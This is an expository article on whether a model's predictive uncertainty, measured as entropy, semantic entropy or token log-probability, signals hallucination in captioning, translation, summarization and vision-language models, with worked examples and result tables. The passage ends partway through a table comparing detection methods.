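# Predictive uncertainty as a signal of hallucination in conditional text generation

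## Generating text from a source, and what counts as hallucination

Conditional text generation means producing text from a given input, called the source. Examples include writing a caption for a photograph, a sentence from a table, a summary of a news article, or an English translation of a German sentence. The text has to be faithful to the source. Neural networks now do most of this work and write fluently, but their output sometimes includes content the source does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucinated content reads as smoothly as the rest, so a reader without the source is unlikely to notice it. People therefore look for a warning sign in the model itself, and one candidate is its uncertainty. A generator computes a probability for every word it could write next, and those probabilities may be more spread out when it is about to hallucinate.

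Xiao and Wang (2021) give a simple example in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*. A captioning model receives a photograph of a vase of flowers and writes "a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a table", but the photograph shows no table. The caption is grammatical and otherwise accurate, and vases usually stand on tables.

### From probabilities to text

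The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Write $x$ for the source and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is then a product of single predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each factor comes from a distribution over the entire vocabulary that depends on the context, which is the source together with the tokens written so far. For the vase caption, the first factor is the probability of "a" given the photograph. The factor for "table" depends on the photograph and the ten words before it. The words "sitting on top of a" make a piece of furniture a likely continuation whatever the photograph shows.

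Developers train such a model to give high probability to text that humans wrote. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that no term in this training objective refers to the world, so high probability means that text is typical, not that it is correct.

The product only gives probabilities, so a decoding method has to pick the caption's tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "a vase filled with flowers" the model gives "sitting" a probability of 0.40, "on" 0.35 and the end-of-text marker 0.25.

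Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, here "sitting". Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it stops after "flowers" in a quarter of runs and continues in the rest. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each by every possible token, and retains those with the highest summed log-probability. With a beam of two, it keeps both "sitting" and "on". If "sitting" leads to "on" with probability 0.5, that path has probability 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. If "on" leads to "a" with probability 0.9, that path has probability 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 and ranks higher. Greedy search would already have discarded the higher-ranked path, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this early pruning as greedy search's main weakness.

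Beam search also prunes candidates. It dropped the caption that stops after "flowers", the only faithful one of the three, because that caption ranked third. If "table" now follows "on a" with probability 0.7, the longer caption scores at most 0.22, below the dropped caption's 0.25. An exhaustive search would have returned the short caption, because the raw score favours brevity whatever the photograph shows. Each further token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one. In the translation experiments of *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), the model even gave the empty translation its highest score for 51.8% of sentences, and beam search produced usable text because it failed to find that optimum.

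*If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) concludes that high probability under the model is not enough to make a text what people want. Developers usually address this by dividing the log-probability by the length of the output. Beam search is still reasonable when the source largely determines the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for translation and summarization, but warns that it produces generic, repetitive text in open-ended writing.

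### Unsupported, incomplete, wrong or merely absent

A hallucination is generated content that the source does not support, even if that content is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore treats faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination and treats factuality as a separate notion.

The caption "a vase" is poor because it omits the flowers, but it contains no hallucination because the photograph supports all of it. In translation, *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) does not count omitting part of the source as hallucination, but notes that some earlier work did.

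They also exclude mistranslated names and dates, reasoning that a wrong name is a failed attempt to translate something in the source sentence, however serious the mistake may be for a user. This distinction is harder to maintain outside translation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a summarizer that changed the name of the British politician Zac Goldsmith to "Zac Goldwin", and counts the error as a hallucination.

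The most contested case is a statement that is true but absent from the source. The article about Goldsmith concerned the London mayoral election and never gave the year, but the journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. They would tolerate it where it improves the summary, and they say the field has no consensus. Journalists often add information that isn't in the article. In a sample of 500 BBC articles, annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the human-written summaries. Models are much less accurate when they add information. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries were false (extrinsic hallucinations add information from outside the document, while intrinsic ones misrepresent what it contains).

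Under a source-based definition, "2016" is still a hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to current language models that answer from supplied documents. Other work uses the word more broadly. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how its meaning changed from translations unrelated to their source to any false statement by a chatbot, and they show that the same answer can count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. Suppose a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher would say the reply contradicts the source, while a researcher in open question answering would accept it as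 true.

### Measuring it, task by task

For captions, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It covers 80 types of object that annotators have marked in MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. A program picks out the objects in a generated caption, maps synonyms onto the 80 types ("player" becomes "person"), and checks each against a list of what the image contains. Two ratios follow:

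$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

For each image, Rohrbach and colleagues combined the marked objects with those that people named in their captions, because using either list alone made the hallucination rate look too high. The marking scheme has only "dining table", but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Captions also leave out much of what is in view.

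In the vase caption, the program would find two objects, the vase and the table, so CHAIRi is one half. Flowers are not among the 80 types, so CHAIR would have detected nothing if the model had invented the flowers instead. It also does not detect wrong colours, counts, positions or actions, which is why *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) adds other tests for them. Nor does it penalise omissions, so a caption that names no objects is never counted as hallucinating. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports the share of real objects that the captions mention. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, applying it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, where a larger share of the content presumably falls outside the 80 types.

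Tables have no comparable inventory, so people judge whether the text is faithful. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset in which the source is a Wikipedia table with certain cells highlighted and the output is one sentence about those cells. A rater calls the sentence faithful only if the table, or one of the human-written reference sentences, supports every piece of information in it. By that standard, 93.6% of the references were faithful, compared with 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs from the two best models of the time.

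The rating is all or nothing, so a sentence with one wrong digit gets the same mark as a wholly invented one. A claim missing from the table can also pass if a reference contains it. A separate coverage score measures omissions, which were common. Roughly half of the models' sentences were less informative than the reference. *SCOPE* (2025) instead had annotators choose the more faithful of two descriptions, and told them to mark down additions even when true. This removes the exception for claims found only in a reference, but a preference between two systems does not measure how often either one hallucinates.

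In translation, output counts as a hallucination when it is detached from the source sentence. Guerreiro and Voita's group had professional translators label German-to-English output for this, and the resulting corpus was later used to compare detectors. Some hallucinations oscillate, repeating the same phrase ("Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia"). Others are fluent but strongly detached, as when a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a remark about a centrally located Stockholm hotel. Fully detached hallucinations keep nothing of the source. For example, an invitation to open the windows and take in the view was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

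This standard is much stricter than the one for captions. A translation that added one table to an otherwise accurate sentence would probably count as an ordinary error. Readers also judge detachment from the text alone, and Guerreiro and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the model disregarded the source while writing. Because the standards differ, hallucination rates from different tasks are not comparable, and a signal that works for one kind of hallucination may not work for another.

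### Scores for quality and for detection

Methods that reduce hallucination often make the text worse in other respects, which researchers estimate with a few automatic scores. BLEU, developed for translation, measures how many short word sequences the output shares with reference texts. CIDEr compares a caption with several human captions of the same image and gives more weight to distinctive wording. ROUGE, developed for summarization, counts shared words (ROUGE-1), shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words in common (ROUGE-L).

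None of these scores is a good guide to faithfulness. In one example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a caption that says a woman is sitting on a bench, when the image has no bench, gets a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption gets 0.54. Maynez and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE and human judgements of faithfulness. So a fall in these scores may mean that the text is worse, or just that it is less like the references.

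AUROC is the usual measure for methods that flag outputs instead of changing them. It is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct item, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on how rare hallucinations are, which makes comparison easier but can make a detector look better than it is in practice. When only a few outputs in a thousand are hallucinated, a detector can have a high AUROC even though most of the outputs it flags are false alarms.

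### Explanations before 2021

Early work explained hallucination one task at a time. For captions, Rohrbach and colleagues suspected two causes, misreading the image and relying too much on language patterns. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's mistakes the captioners' mistakes resembled. For a plate of broccoli captioned with a non-existent fork, the word-only model ranked "fork" first, and the image model did not list it. Across several variants of one captioner, those that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to the word-only model's. Nearly every model they tested hallucinated a dining table more than any other object, often after "sitting" or "top", as in the vase caption.

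In data-to-text generation, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation* that models hallucinate especially when the reference texts in their training pairs correspond only loosely to the data. A model trained on sentences containing extra facts learns to add extra facts. Their cleaning procedure removed more than half of the mismatch in a restaurant dataset, and a standard model trained on the cleaned data got more of its content right. But mismatched references do not explain all hallucination. Parikh and colleagues had annotators remove unsupported phrases from the references before training, and about a quarter of the sentences from their best models were still unfaithful.

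Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, pointed to domain shift, meaning input unlike the training text, as a cause of hallucination in translation. They trained a German-to-English system on medical documents and tested it on software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. It translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as a statement about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment. One annotator, who counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent, found hallucinations in 2% of translations of medical text and 35% of the rest. An older phrase-based statistical system reached only 4% on the same unfamiliar texts. The high rate therefore depends on the model as well as the input, since the model must be able to write fluently without covering the source. *On Exposure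 Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found similar rates and added a further cause. A model is trained to continue human text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

Xiao and Wang proposed in 2021 that these explanations share a common theme of predictive uncertainty. They measured it as entropy, the spread of probability over the possible next tokens. Two of the three explanations fit well, since mismatched training data and unfamiliar input are both known to increase the uncertainty that comes from a model's limited knowledge. Reliance on language patterns fits less well. A captioner trained on thousands of examples of "sitting on top of a table" may confidently predict a table that isn't in the image, and Xiao and Wang acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

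## Why a spread-out prediction should signal hallucination

Xiao and Wang build their case from a single step of generation. Suppose a captioner has written "a man standing next to a red" about a photograph of a man with a bicycle. The photograph shows no other vehicle, so "bike" and "bicycle" would be faithful next tokens, while "motorcycle" and "car" would not. Write $c_i$ for the context at step $i$ (here the photograph and the seven words so far) and $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary. The tokens that would state something the source does not support form a set, $U_i$. If the decoder samples the next token at random from the model's distribution, the probability of hallucinating at this step is the total probability of that set:

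$$P(\text{hallucination at step } i) = \sum_{v \in U_i} p(v \mid c_i)$$

The set depends on the words already written as well as on the source. Suppose the photograph in the vase example shows nothing underneath the vase. After "a vase filled with flowers", the model has several faithful ways to continue. After "a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a", it has almost none, since any object it names will be an invention. A model certain of "table" and a model split between "table" and "shelf" then hallucinate with the same probability. Xiao and Wang concede that a program can rarely work out the set, so experimenters use task-specific rules. CHAIR, for example, uses one list of objects per photograph, whatever words come before.

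The uncertainty of the prediction is its entropy, a sum over the whole vocabulary. Every token is either supported or unsupported, so the sum splits in two:

$$H(y_i \mid c_i) = \underbrace{-\sum_{v \notin U_i} p(v \mid c_i) \ln p(v \mid c_i)}_{\text{supported part}} \; \underbrace{-\sum_{v \in U_i} p(v \mid c_i) \ln p(v \mid c_i)}_{\text{unsupported part}}$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is greatest when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. If two tokens each have half the probability, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

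The supported part reflects the choice among suitable ways of describing the source. The unsupported part grows when tokens the source doesn't support receive a lot of probability, which Xiao and Wang attribute to confusing contexts or insufficient training. A hallucination probability near zero requires an unsupported part near zero, and the unsupported part adds to the total entropy. So the more spread out a prediction is, the more likely it is that some of the probability has landed on unsupported tokens. Xiao and Wang offer this last step as an intuition to test. They note that the equations don't imply a monotonic relationship, so higher entropy need not come with a higher hallucination probability.

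Three possible predictions for the bicycle photograph show why:

| Prediction for the next token | Entropy (nats) | Unsupported part | Hallucination probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bike" 0.5, "bicycle" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| "bicycle" 0.5, "motorcycle" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| "motorcycle" 0.97, "bicycle" 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A prediction split evenly between two names for a bicycle has the same entropy as one split evenly between "bicycle" and "motorcycle". A prediction that strongly favours "motorcycle" is nearly always wrong, but it has by far the lowest entropy of the three, so anyone using entropy to decide which captions to check would check it last.

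### An inference that runs one way

A token with probability $p$ contributes $-p \ln p$ to the entropy. This contribution is zero at $p = 0$, rises to a maximum of 0.37 when $p$ is also 0.37, and falls back to zero at $p = 1$. A token with probability 0.97 contributes 0.03 nats, and so does a token with probability 0.006. A small contribution from unsupported tokens can therefore mean that they have almost no probability, or that one of them has nearly all of it.

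The entropy contributed by unsupported tokens goes to zero as their total probability does, but a small contribution does not imply a small probability. If $n$ unsupported tokens have a total probability of $\varepsilon$, they contribute at most $\varepsilon \ln(n/\varepsilon)$, which they reach when they share that probability equally. This maximum falls slowly with $\varepsilon$ when the vocabulary is large. With 50,000 unsupported tokens, a total probability of 0.01 can contribute up to 0.15 nats, five times as much as "motorcycle" does at 0.97. So even if the unsupported tokens' contribution could be observed on its own, it could not be used to rank predictions by risk.

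Low total entropy $H$ shows that a single token dominates, but not that the source supports that token. The most probable token always has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, so an entropy of 0.13 implies a token with a probability of 0.87 or more.

The decoder weakens the link further. Xiao and Wang's formula assumes random sampling, but *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes that systems for translation, summarization and similar tasks usually use beam search. Greedy search is a simpler example. If the model gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.6 and "motorcycle" 0.4, a greedy decoder always writes "bicycle", so the 40% on "motorcycle" does no harm at that step. Under greedy decoding, a spread-out prediction is a warning only to the extent that it makes an unsupported token more likely to rank first.

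### Why confident errors should be uncommon

Entropy is useful only if confident errors, such as a probability of 0.97 on "motorcycle", are rare. The equations don't guarantee this, so we also have to assume that the model is calibrated. For example, about 97% of the predictions to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.97 are right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training could make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Suppose that on many questions a model gives 70% of its probability to one answer, and that this answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all such answers would reduce the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. Because this improvement is easy to make, training probably makes it. In free text, the same answer can begin with different tokens, as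 in "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so the model can make the adjustment only if it has information about which answer it will give before it writes the first word.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such easy improvement exists, and gave weaker, partial proofs for the rest of the mechanism. They then tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only next-token training, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that makes a model follow requests, broke the calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. The premise is therefore more plausible for an older captioner or translator, trained only to predict reference texts, than for a current assistant.

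Even a well-calibrated model only matches its probabilities to its reference texts, which may contain unsupported content, as most of the BBC summaries did. A summarizer perfectly calibrated to such data would give high probability to unsupported additions wherever journalists usually make them, so it would hallucinate with low entropy.

### How a source narrows the options

The argument so far has not relied on the source being informative. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* separates directed generation, such as translation, summarization and data-to-text, from open-ended generation, such as continuing a story. In directed generation, the input tightly constrains the output. A model's prediction for the next noun in a story may be spread out because many nouns would fit. A captioner has one photograph to describe, so spread on a noun more often reflects uncertainty about what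 the photograph shows.

Information theory gives this idea an exact form. Let $k$ be the number of supported tokens at some step and $\varepsilon$ the total probability of the unsupported ones. Then

$$H \le h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\ln k + \varepsilon \ln(|\mathcal{V}| - k)$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. (The case $k = 1$ is known as Fano's inequality.) Take a vocabulary of 50,000 and an entropy of 3 nats. If the source supports only two tokens, the inequality requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.18. If it supports a hundred, $\varepsilon$ can be zero, because a hundred equally likely tokens already have an entropy of 4.6. So the fewer continuations the source allows, the lower the entropy at which some probability must fall on unsupported tokens.

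One way to estimate how many continuations a source allows is to give several people the same input. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) uses datasets with at least five human outputs per input and measures how far pairs of outputs differ in wording, grammar and meaning. People varied little when translating or simplifying a sentence and most when replying in a conversation. The stories they wrote shared much of their grammar but differed in wording and content. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) counts the edits needed to turn one reference into another and finds more variation in translation than in grammar correction.

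Even a tightly constrained task allows more than one correct output. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) points out that a translation can be more or less literal, and that the target language may require a gender, tense or number that the source leaves open. For instance, an English sentence about "my friend" may not indicate whether the German should be "mein Freund" or "meine Freundin", so a model that splits its probability between the two is representing the sentence correctly.

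The human evidence supports the claim that sources narrow what is acceptable, but it is less clear whether a model's entropy follows that narrowing. Giulianelli's group compared the human variation with samples from one model per task. The models varied more than people did in stories and dialogue, and less in translation and simplification. This helps the signal slightly, since a translation model that favours few wordings will produce fewer false alarms from paraphrase, though the wording it favours may still be unfaithful.

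Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, tested the connection more directly. They describe hallucination on factual questions as a model's range of outputs expanding beyond the correct answers, which is close to Xiao and Wang's account of probability going to unsupported tokens. They wrote 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt clearly allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a river" and "Name a river in Brazil". A good measure of spread should be higher for the looser prompt. On five instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, entropy ranked 42% to 61% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Two versions of EigenScore, which measures how widely sampled answers scatter when converted into vectors, ranked 59% to 75% correctly. The models may be partly responsible for entropy's poor results, since their outputs may not become more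 varied when the prompt allows more answers. But entropy is also partly responsible, because other measures did better on the same models.

Those prompts had no source document. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) studied prompts that include one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. If a source narrows the options, adding a relevant document should change the model's uncertainty in predictable ways. Suppose a model correctly answers that Manchester United's stadium is Old Trafford. A passage confirming this should lower its uncertainty. If the model instead answers "Wembley Stadium" and gives the same answer after the passage is added, its uncertainty should rise. An irrelevant passage that leaves the answer unchanged should have little effect on the uncertainty.

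Soudani and colleagues set out five such conditions and checked existing methods, including entropy over sampled answers, against them. The methods met only two and violated the other three in most cases. They were inconsistent at picking out wrong answers, and mostly got worse at it when the prompt contained documents. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a source automatically makes uncertainty more informative.

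*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.85 between token entropy and hallucination rate over 2,000 answers written from retrieved text. However, manual inspection of 100 high-entropy failures showed that 67 came from the retrieval step, which had returned a passage related to the question but factually contradictory. In those cases, high entropy was a useful sign of a bad source, but not of a model departing from a good one.

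### When only the wording is uncertain

The "bike" and "bicycle" prediction illustrates a general objection. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has high entropy, even though it is not uncertain about anything a user cares about. They therefore measure entropy over meanings instead of wordings, and call this semantic entropy.

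The procedure begins by sampling several complete answers to the same input. A program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself but is a full answer to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise entailment to make this judgement. On a set of 300 answers they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for one dataset and 95.5% for the other.

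The last step adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy of the result. Writing $m$ for a meaning and $s$ for an answer that expresses it,

$$p(m \mid x) = \sum_{s \in m} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{m} p(m \mid x) \ln p(m \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats, and grouping the answers by meaning doesn't change it because all three differ. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group with probability 0.9, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

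They tested the method on OPT, a family of openly available language models, with ten sampled answers per question. On the largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without a source. On CoQA, where a passage accompanies each question, its AUROC was 0.77. Semantic entropy did better than ordinary entropy on both datasets.

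The number of distinct meanings among the ten answers helps explain the difference between the datasets. On TriviaQA, questions the model got wrong produced 3.89 meanings on average and questions it got right produced 1.89. On CoQA, where the model had a passage to read, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27, so its answers mostly agreed even when they were wrong. That fits the idea that a source narrows the output, but the narrowing also left a smaller difference between wrong and right answers for the detector to use. The passage may not be the whole explanation, since the CoQA questions were also easier for the model, which answered 82% of them correctly and only 51% of the TriviaQA ones.

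*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applied a refined version of semantic entropy to newer models. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Another version, for models whose providers do not reveal probabilities, performed about as well. It estimates the probability of each meaning as the share of sampled answers that express it, so if eight of ten answers mean the same thing, that meaning gets a probability of 0.8.

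These results concern a different problem from faithfulness to a source. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that come with some of their datasets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. They studied confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant in one run and a neighbouring variant in the next. The method cannot detect errors that are the same every time.

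Grouping by meaning also requires deciding how much detail matters. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer received a high semantic entropy.

Longer texts are harder to handle because their content can vary as well as their wording. One caption may mention the flowers in a photograph and another the window behind them, and both may be faithful. Farquhar's group faced this problem with short biographies written by GPT-4, where one sample might describe a person's family and the next their profession. They broke each biography into separate factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times, and the group scored each claim by the semantic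 entropy of those answers and the original claim. The same approach should work for summaries or captions, but it would require many extra model calls.

Merging outcomes can never increase entropy, so semantic entropy can remove false alarms caused by paraphrase but cannot detect an error on which all the samples agree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates both effects with a small model. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities spread over many phrasings of a single view, and grouping by meaning correctly removes the spread. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so semantic entropy is low, although the model's internal state still showed signs of uncertainty. Samples from one model also cannot capture disagreement between separately trained models. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically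 Diverse Language Generation* (2024) identifies semantic entropy with aleatoric uncertainty over meanings, which is the part that remains when the model's parameters are fixed.

### The position and the chosen word

Entropy at a given position is the same whichever token the decoder picks, which Xiao and Wang acknowledge as a limitation of their analysis. The token log-probability, $\ln p(y_i \mid c_i)$, describes only the chosen token. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p$ over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the two measures are closely related. But entropy can be low even when the chosen token is improbable, because the model may strongly favor a different token.

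In the prediction with "motorcycle" at 0.97 and "bicycle" at 0.03, the entropy is 0.13 nats whichever word the decoder writes. The log-probability is −0.03 for "motorcycle", which looks very safe, and −3.51 for "bicycle", so a detector based on log-probability would flag "bicycle" even though it is the correct word. Entropy can also vary while the log-probability stays the same. A token with a probability of 0.5 always has a log-probability of −0.69, but the entropy is 0.69 if the other half goes to one alternative and 3.80 if it is spread evenly over 500.

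In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) compared entropy and log-probability as detectors of wrong tokens in speech recognition. They explain that entropy relates to the chance of an error at a given position, while log-probability relates to the chance that the chosen token is an error. Log-probability was slightly better. On recordings of meetings, it scored 74.6 and entropy scored 71.7, while guessing would have scored 41.2. On clearly read audiobooks, the scores were 36.3 and 34.7, with guessing at 3.8. They did not run the token-level test on translation, because a word that differs from the reference may still be a correct translation. A speech recording has only one correct transcript, so the comparison leaves out the paraphrase problem almost entirely.

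That problem affects log-probability as well. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that a token's probability is not the probability that the token is a valid continuation. The probabilities in a distribution must sum to 1, so "bike" and "bicycle" can both be correct and still get only 0.5 each. The paper proposes adjusting a token's raw probability using the shape of the distribution, including its entropy. A probability of 0.5 for the chosen word then need not be treated as a 50% chance that the word is acceptable.

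## Are hallucinated words uncertain words?

Xiao and Wang tested their argument first on captions, where CHAIR can label individual words. The four captioning models they trained on MSCOCO differ mainly in how they use the photograph. FC receives a single summary of it before writing the first word. Att2In can give weight to different parts of the photograph as it writes, and BUTD does the same with detected objects and other salient regions. The fourth, Transformer, uses the same kind of network as current language models.

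Xiao and Wang recorded the entropy of the model's prediction at each object word in a caption. They sorted these words into bins by entropy and counted how many in each bin were hallucinated. In all four models, the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy. At high entropy, Transformer hallucinated a larger share of its object words than the other models did, although it had the lowest hallucination rate overall. Both can be true if few of its predictions had such high entropy.

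CHAIR covers only objects, so Xiao and Wang also looked at actions. A program picked out verbs such as "holding" and "eating" from the captions. About 3,500 captions contained one, and Xiao and Wang checked 400 for each model by hand, marking a verb as hallucinated if it did not suit the photograph. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated verbs at each level of entropy, in nats:

| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
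|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8–1.6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2.4–3.2 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| 3.2–4.0 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| Above 4.0 | 31 | 22 | 26 | 44 |

A uniform distribution over 55 tokens has an entropy of 4 nats, so the predictions in the last row are very spread out. Even there, most of the verbs were correct for every model, so deleting all verbs with an entropy above 4 would remove more correct verbs than wrong ones.

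The percentages in the last row may also rest on very few verbs. Xiao and Wang do not give the size of each bin, but Transformer's 43.75% would match 7 wrong verbs out of 16, or 14 out of 32. The upward trend in all four models is more reliable than any single percentage. Transformer's lowest bin also contains some errors, so a confident verb could be wrong even in this small sample.

Xiao and Wang also show a few of BUTD's captions, which they describe as cherry-picked. The entropy at "motorcycle" was 0.58 for a red and black motorcycle in a parking lot and 4.80 for one covered in vines, though the word was right both times. The entropy at "cake" was 5.29 in "a woman holding a cup and a cake", and the photograph had candles in the background that looked like cakes. The entropy at "holding" was 4.76 for a blurred photograph captioned as a young man holding a skateboard, compared with 0.81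 for a man holding a racquet on a tennis court.

In these examples, high entropy occurs where the photograph is hard to interpret, whether or not the model then makes a mistake. The lowest value, 0.09, is for "cake" in "a bride and groom cutting their wedding cake". Few other words can follow "cutting their wedding", so the entropy would probably have been low whatever the photograph showed.

### From captioners to vision-language models

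These captioners, now outdated, wrote one short sentence per photograph. A large vision-language model, which joins an image encoder to a large language model, can write several paragraphs. By the end of a long description, it is continuing from a lot of its own text, and its language component has learned which things usually go together from far more text than the captioners did. Both changes could produce more words that the preceding text makes almost certain, like "cake" in the wedding caption.

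Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for a link between uncertainty and hallucination in MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model. They scored the uncertainty of each object word as its negative token log-probability, so less probable words get higher scores. In MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 200 MSCOCO photographs, most hallucinated objects had high scores and most real ones had low scores.

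Hallucinated objects also tended to come late in a description and to be things that often appear alongside the other objects it mentions, as sky does with grass.

Two hundred descriptions from one model are limited evidence, but Zhou and colleagues also used the three patterns to correct captions. In their method, LURE, a program substitutes a placeholder for each object that has a high score or appears near the end of the description. A second model, which they trained to rewrite descriptions, then uses the photograph to fill each gap or drops the object.

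On MiniGPT-4's descriptions, LURE cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 26.8% to 19.7%. The share was 21.2% when Zhou and colleagues removed uncertainty from the method, and 22.3% when they removed position instead. So uncertainty helped, but position helped slightly more.

They also compared sampling with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word and so should avoid some hallucinations if hallucinated words are improbable. Greedy decoding reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object in all six models they tried, from 71.2% to 55.1% for mPLUG-Owl but only from 26.8% to 25.1% for MiniGPT-4. Sampling less probable words therefore explains only a minority of these hallucinations.

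### How much position alone can do

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested how well position alone detects hallucinations. They asked six openly available models to describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs in detail and used CHAIR to mark the hallucinated objects. They scored each object at its first mention, using the first token if the word had several. They excluded "orange" because CHAIR repeatedly counted the colour as the fruit.

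Their position score is the number of tokens between the start of the caption and the object. The normalised version divides this by the caption's length. Neither version uses the photograph or the meaning of the words. The table compares the normalised version with the two measures of uncertainty, by AUROC in percent:

| Model | Log-probability | Entropy | Normalised position |
|---|---|---|---|
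| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2 | 73.6 | 84.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4 | 73.4 | 84.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1 | 82.5 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5 | 68.5 | 74.2 |
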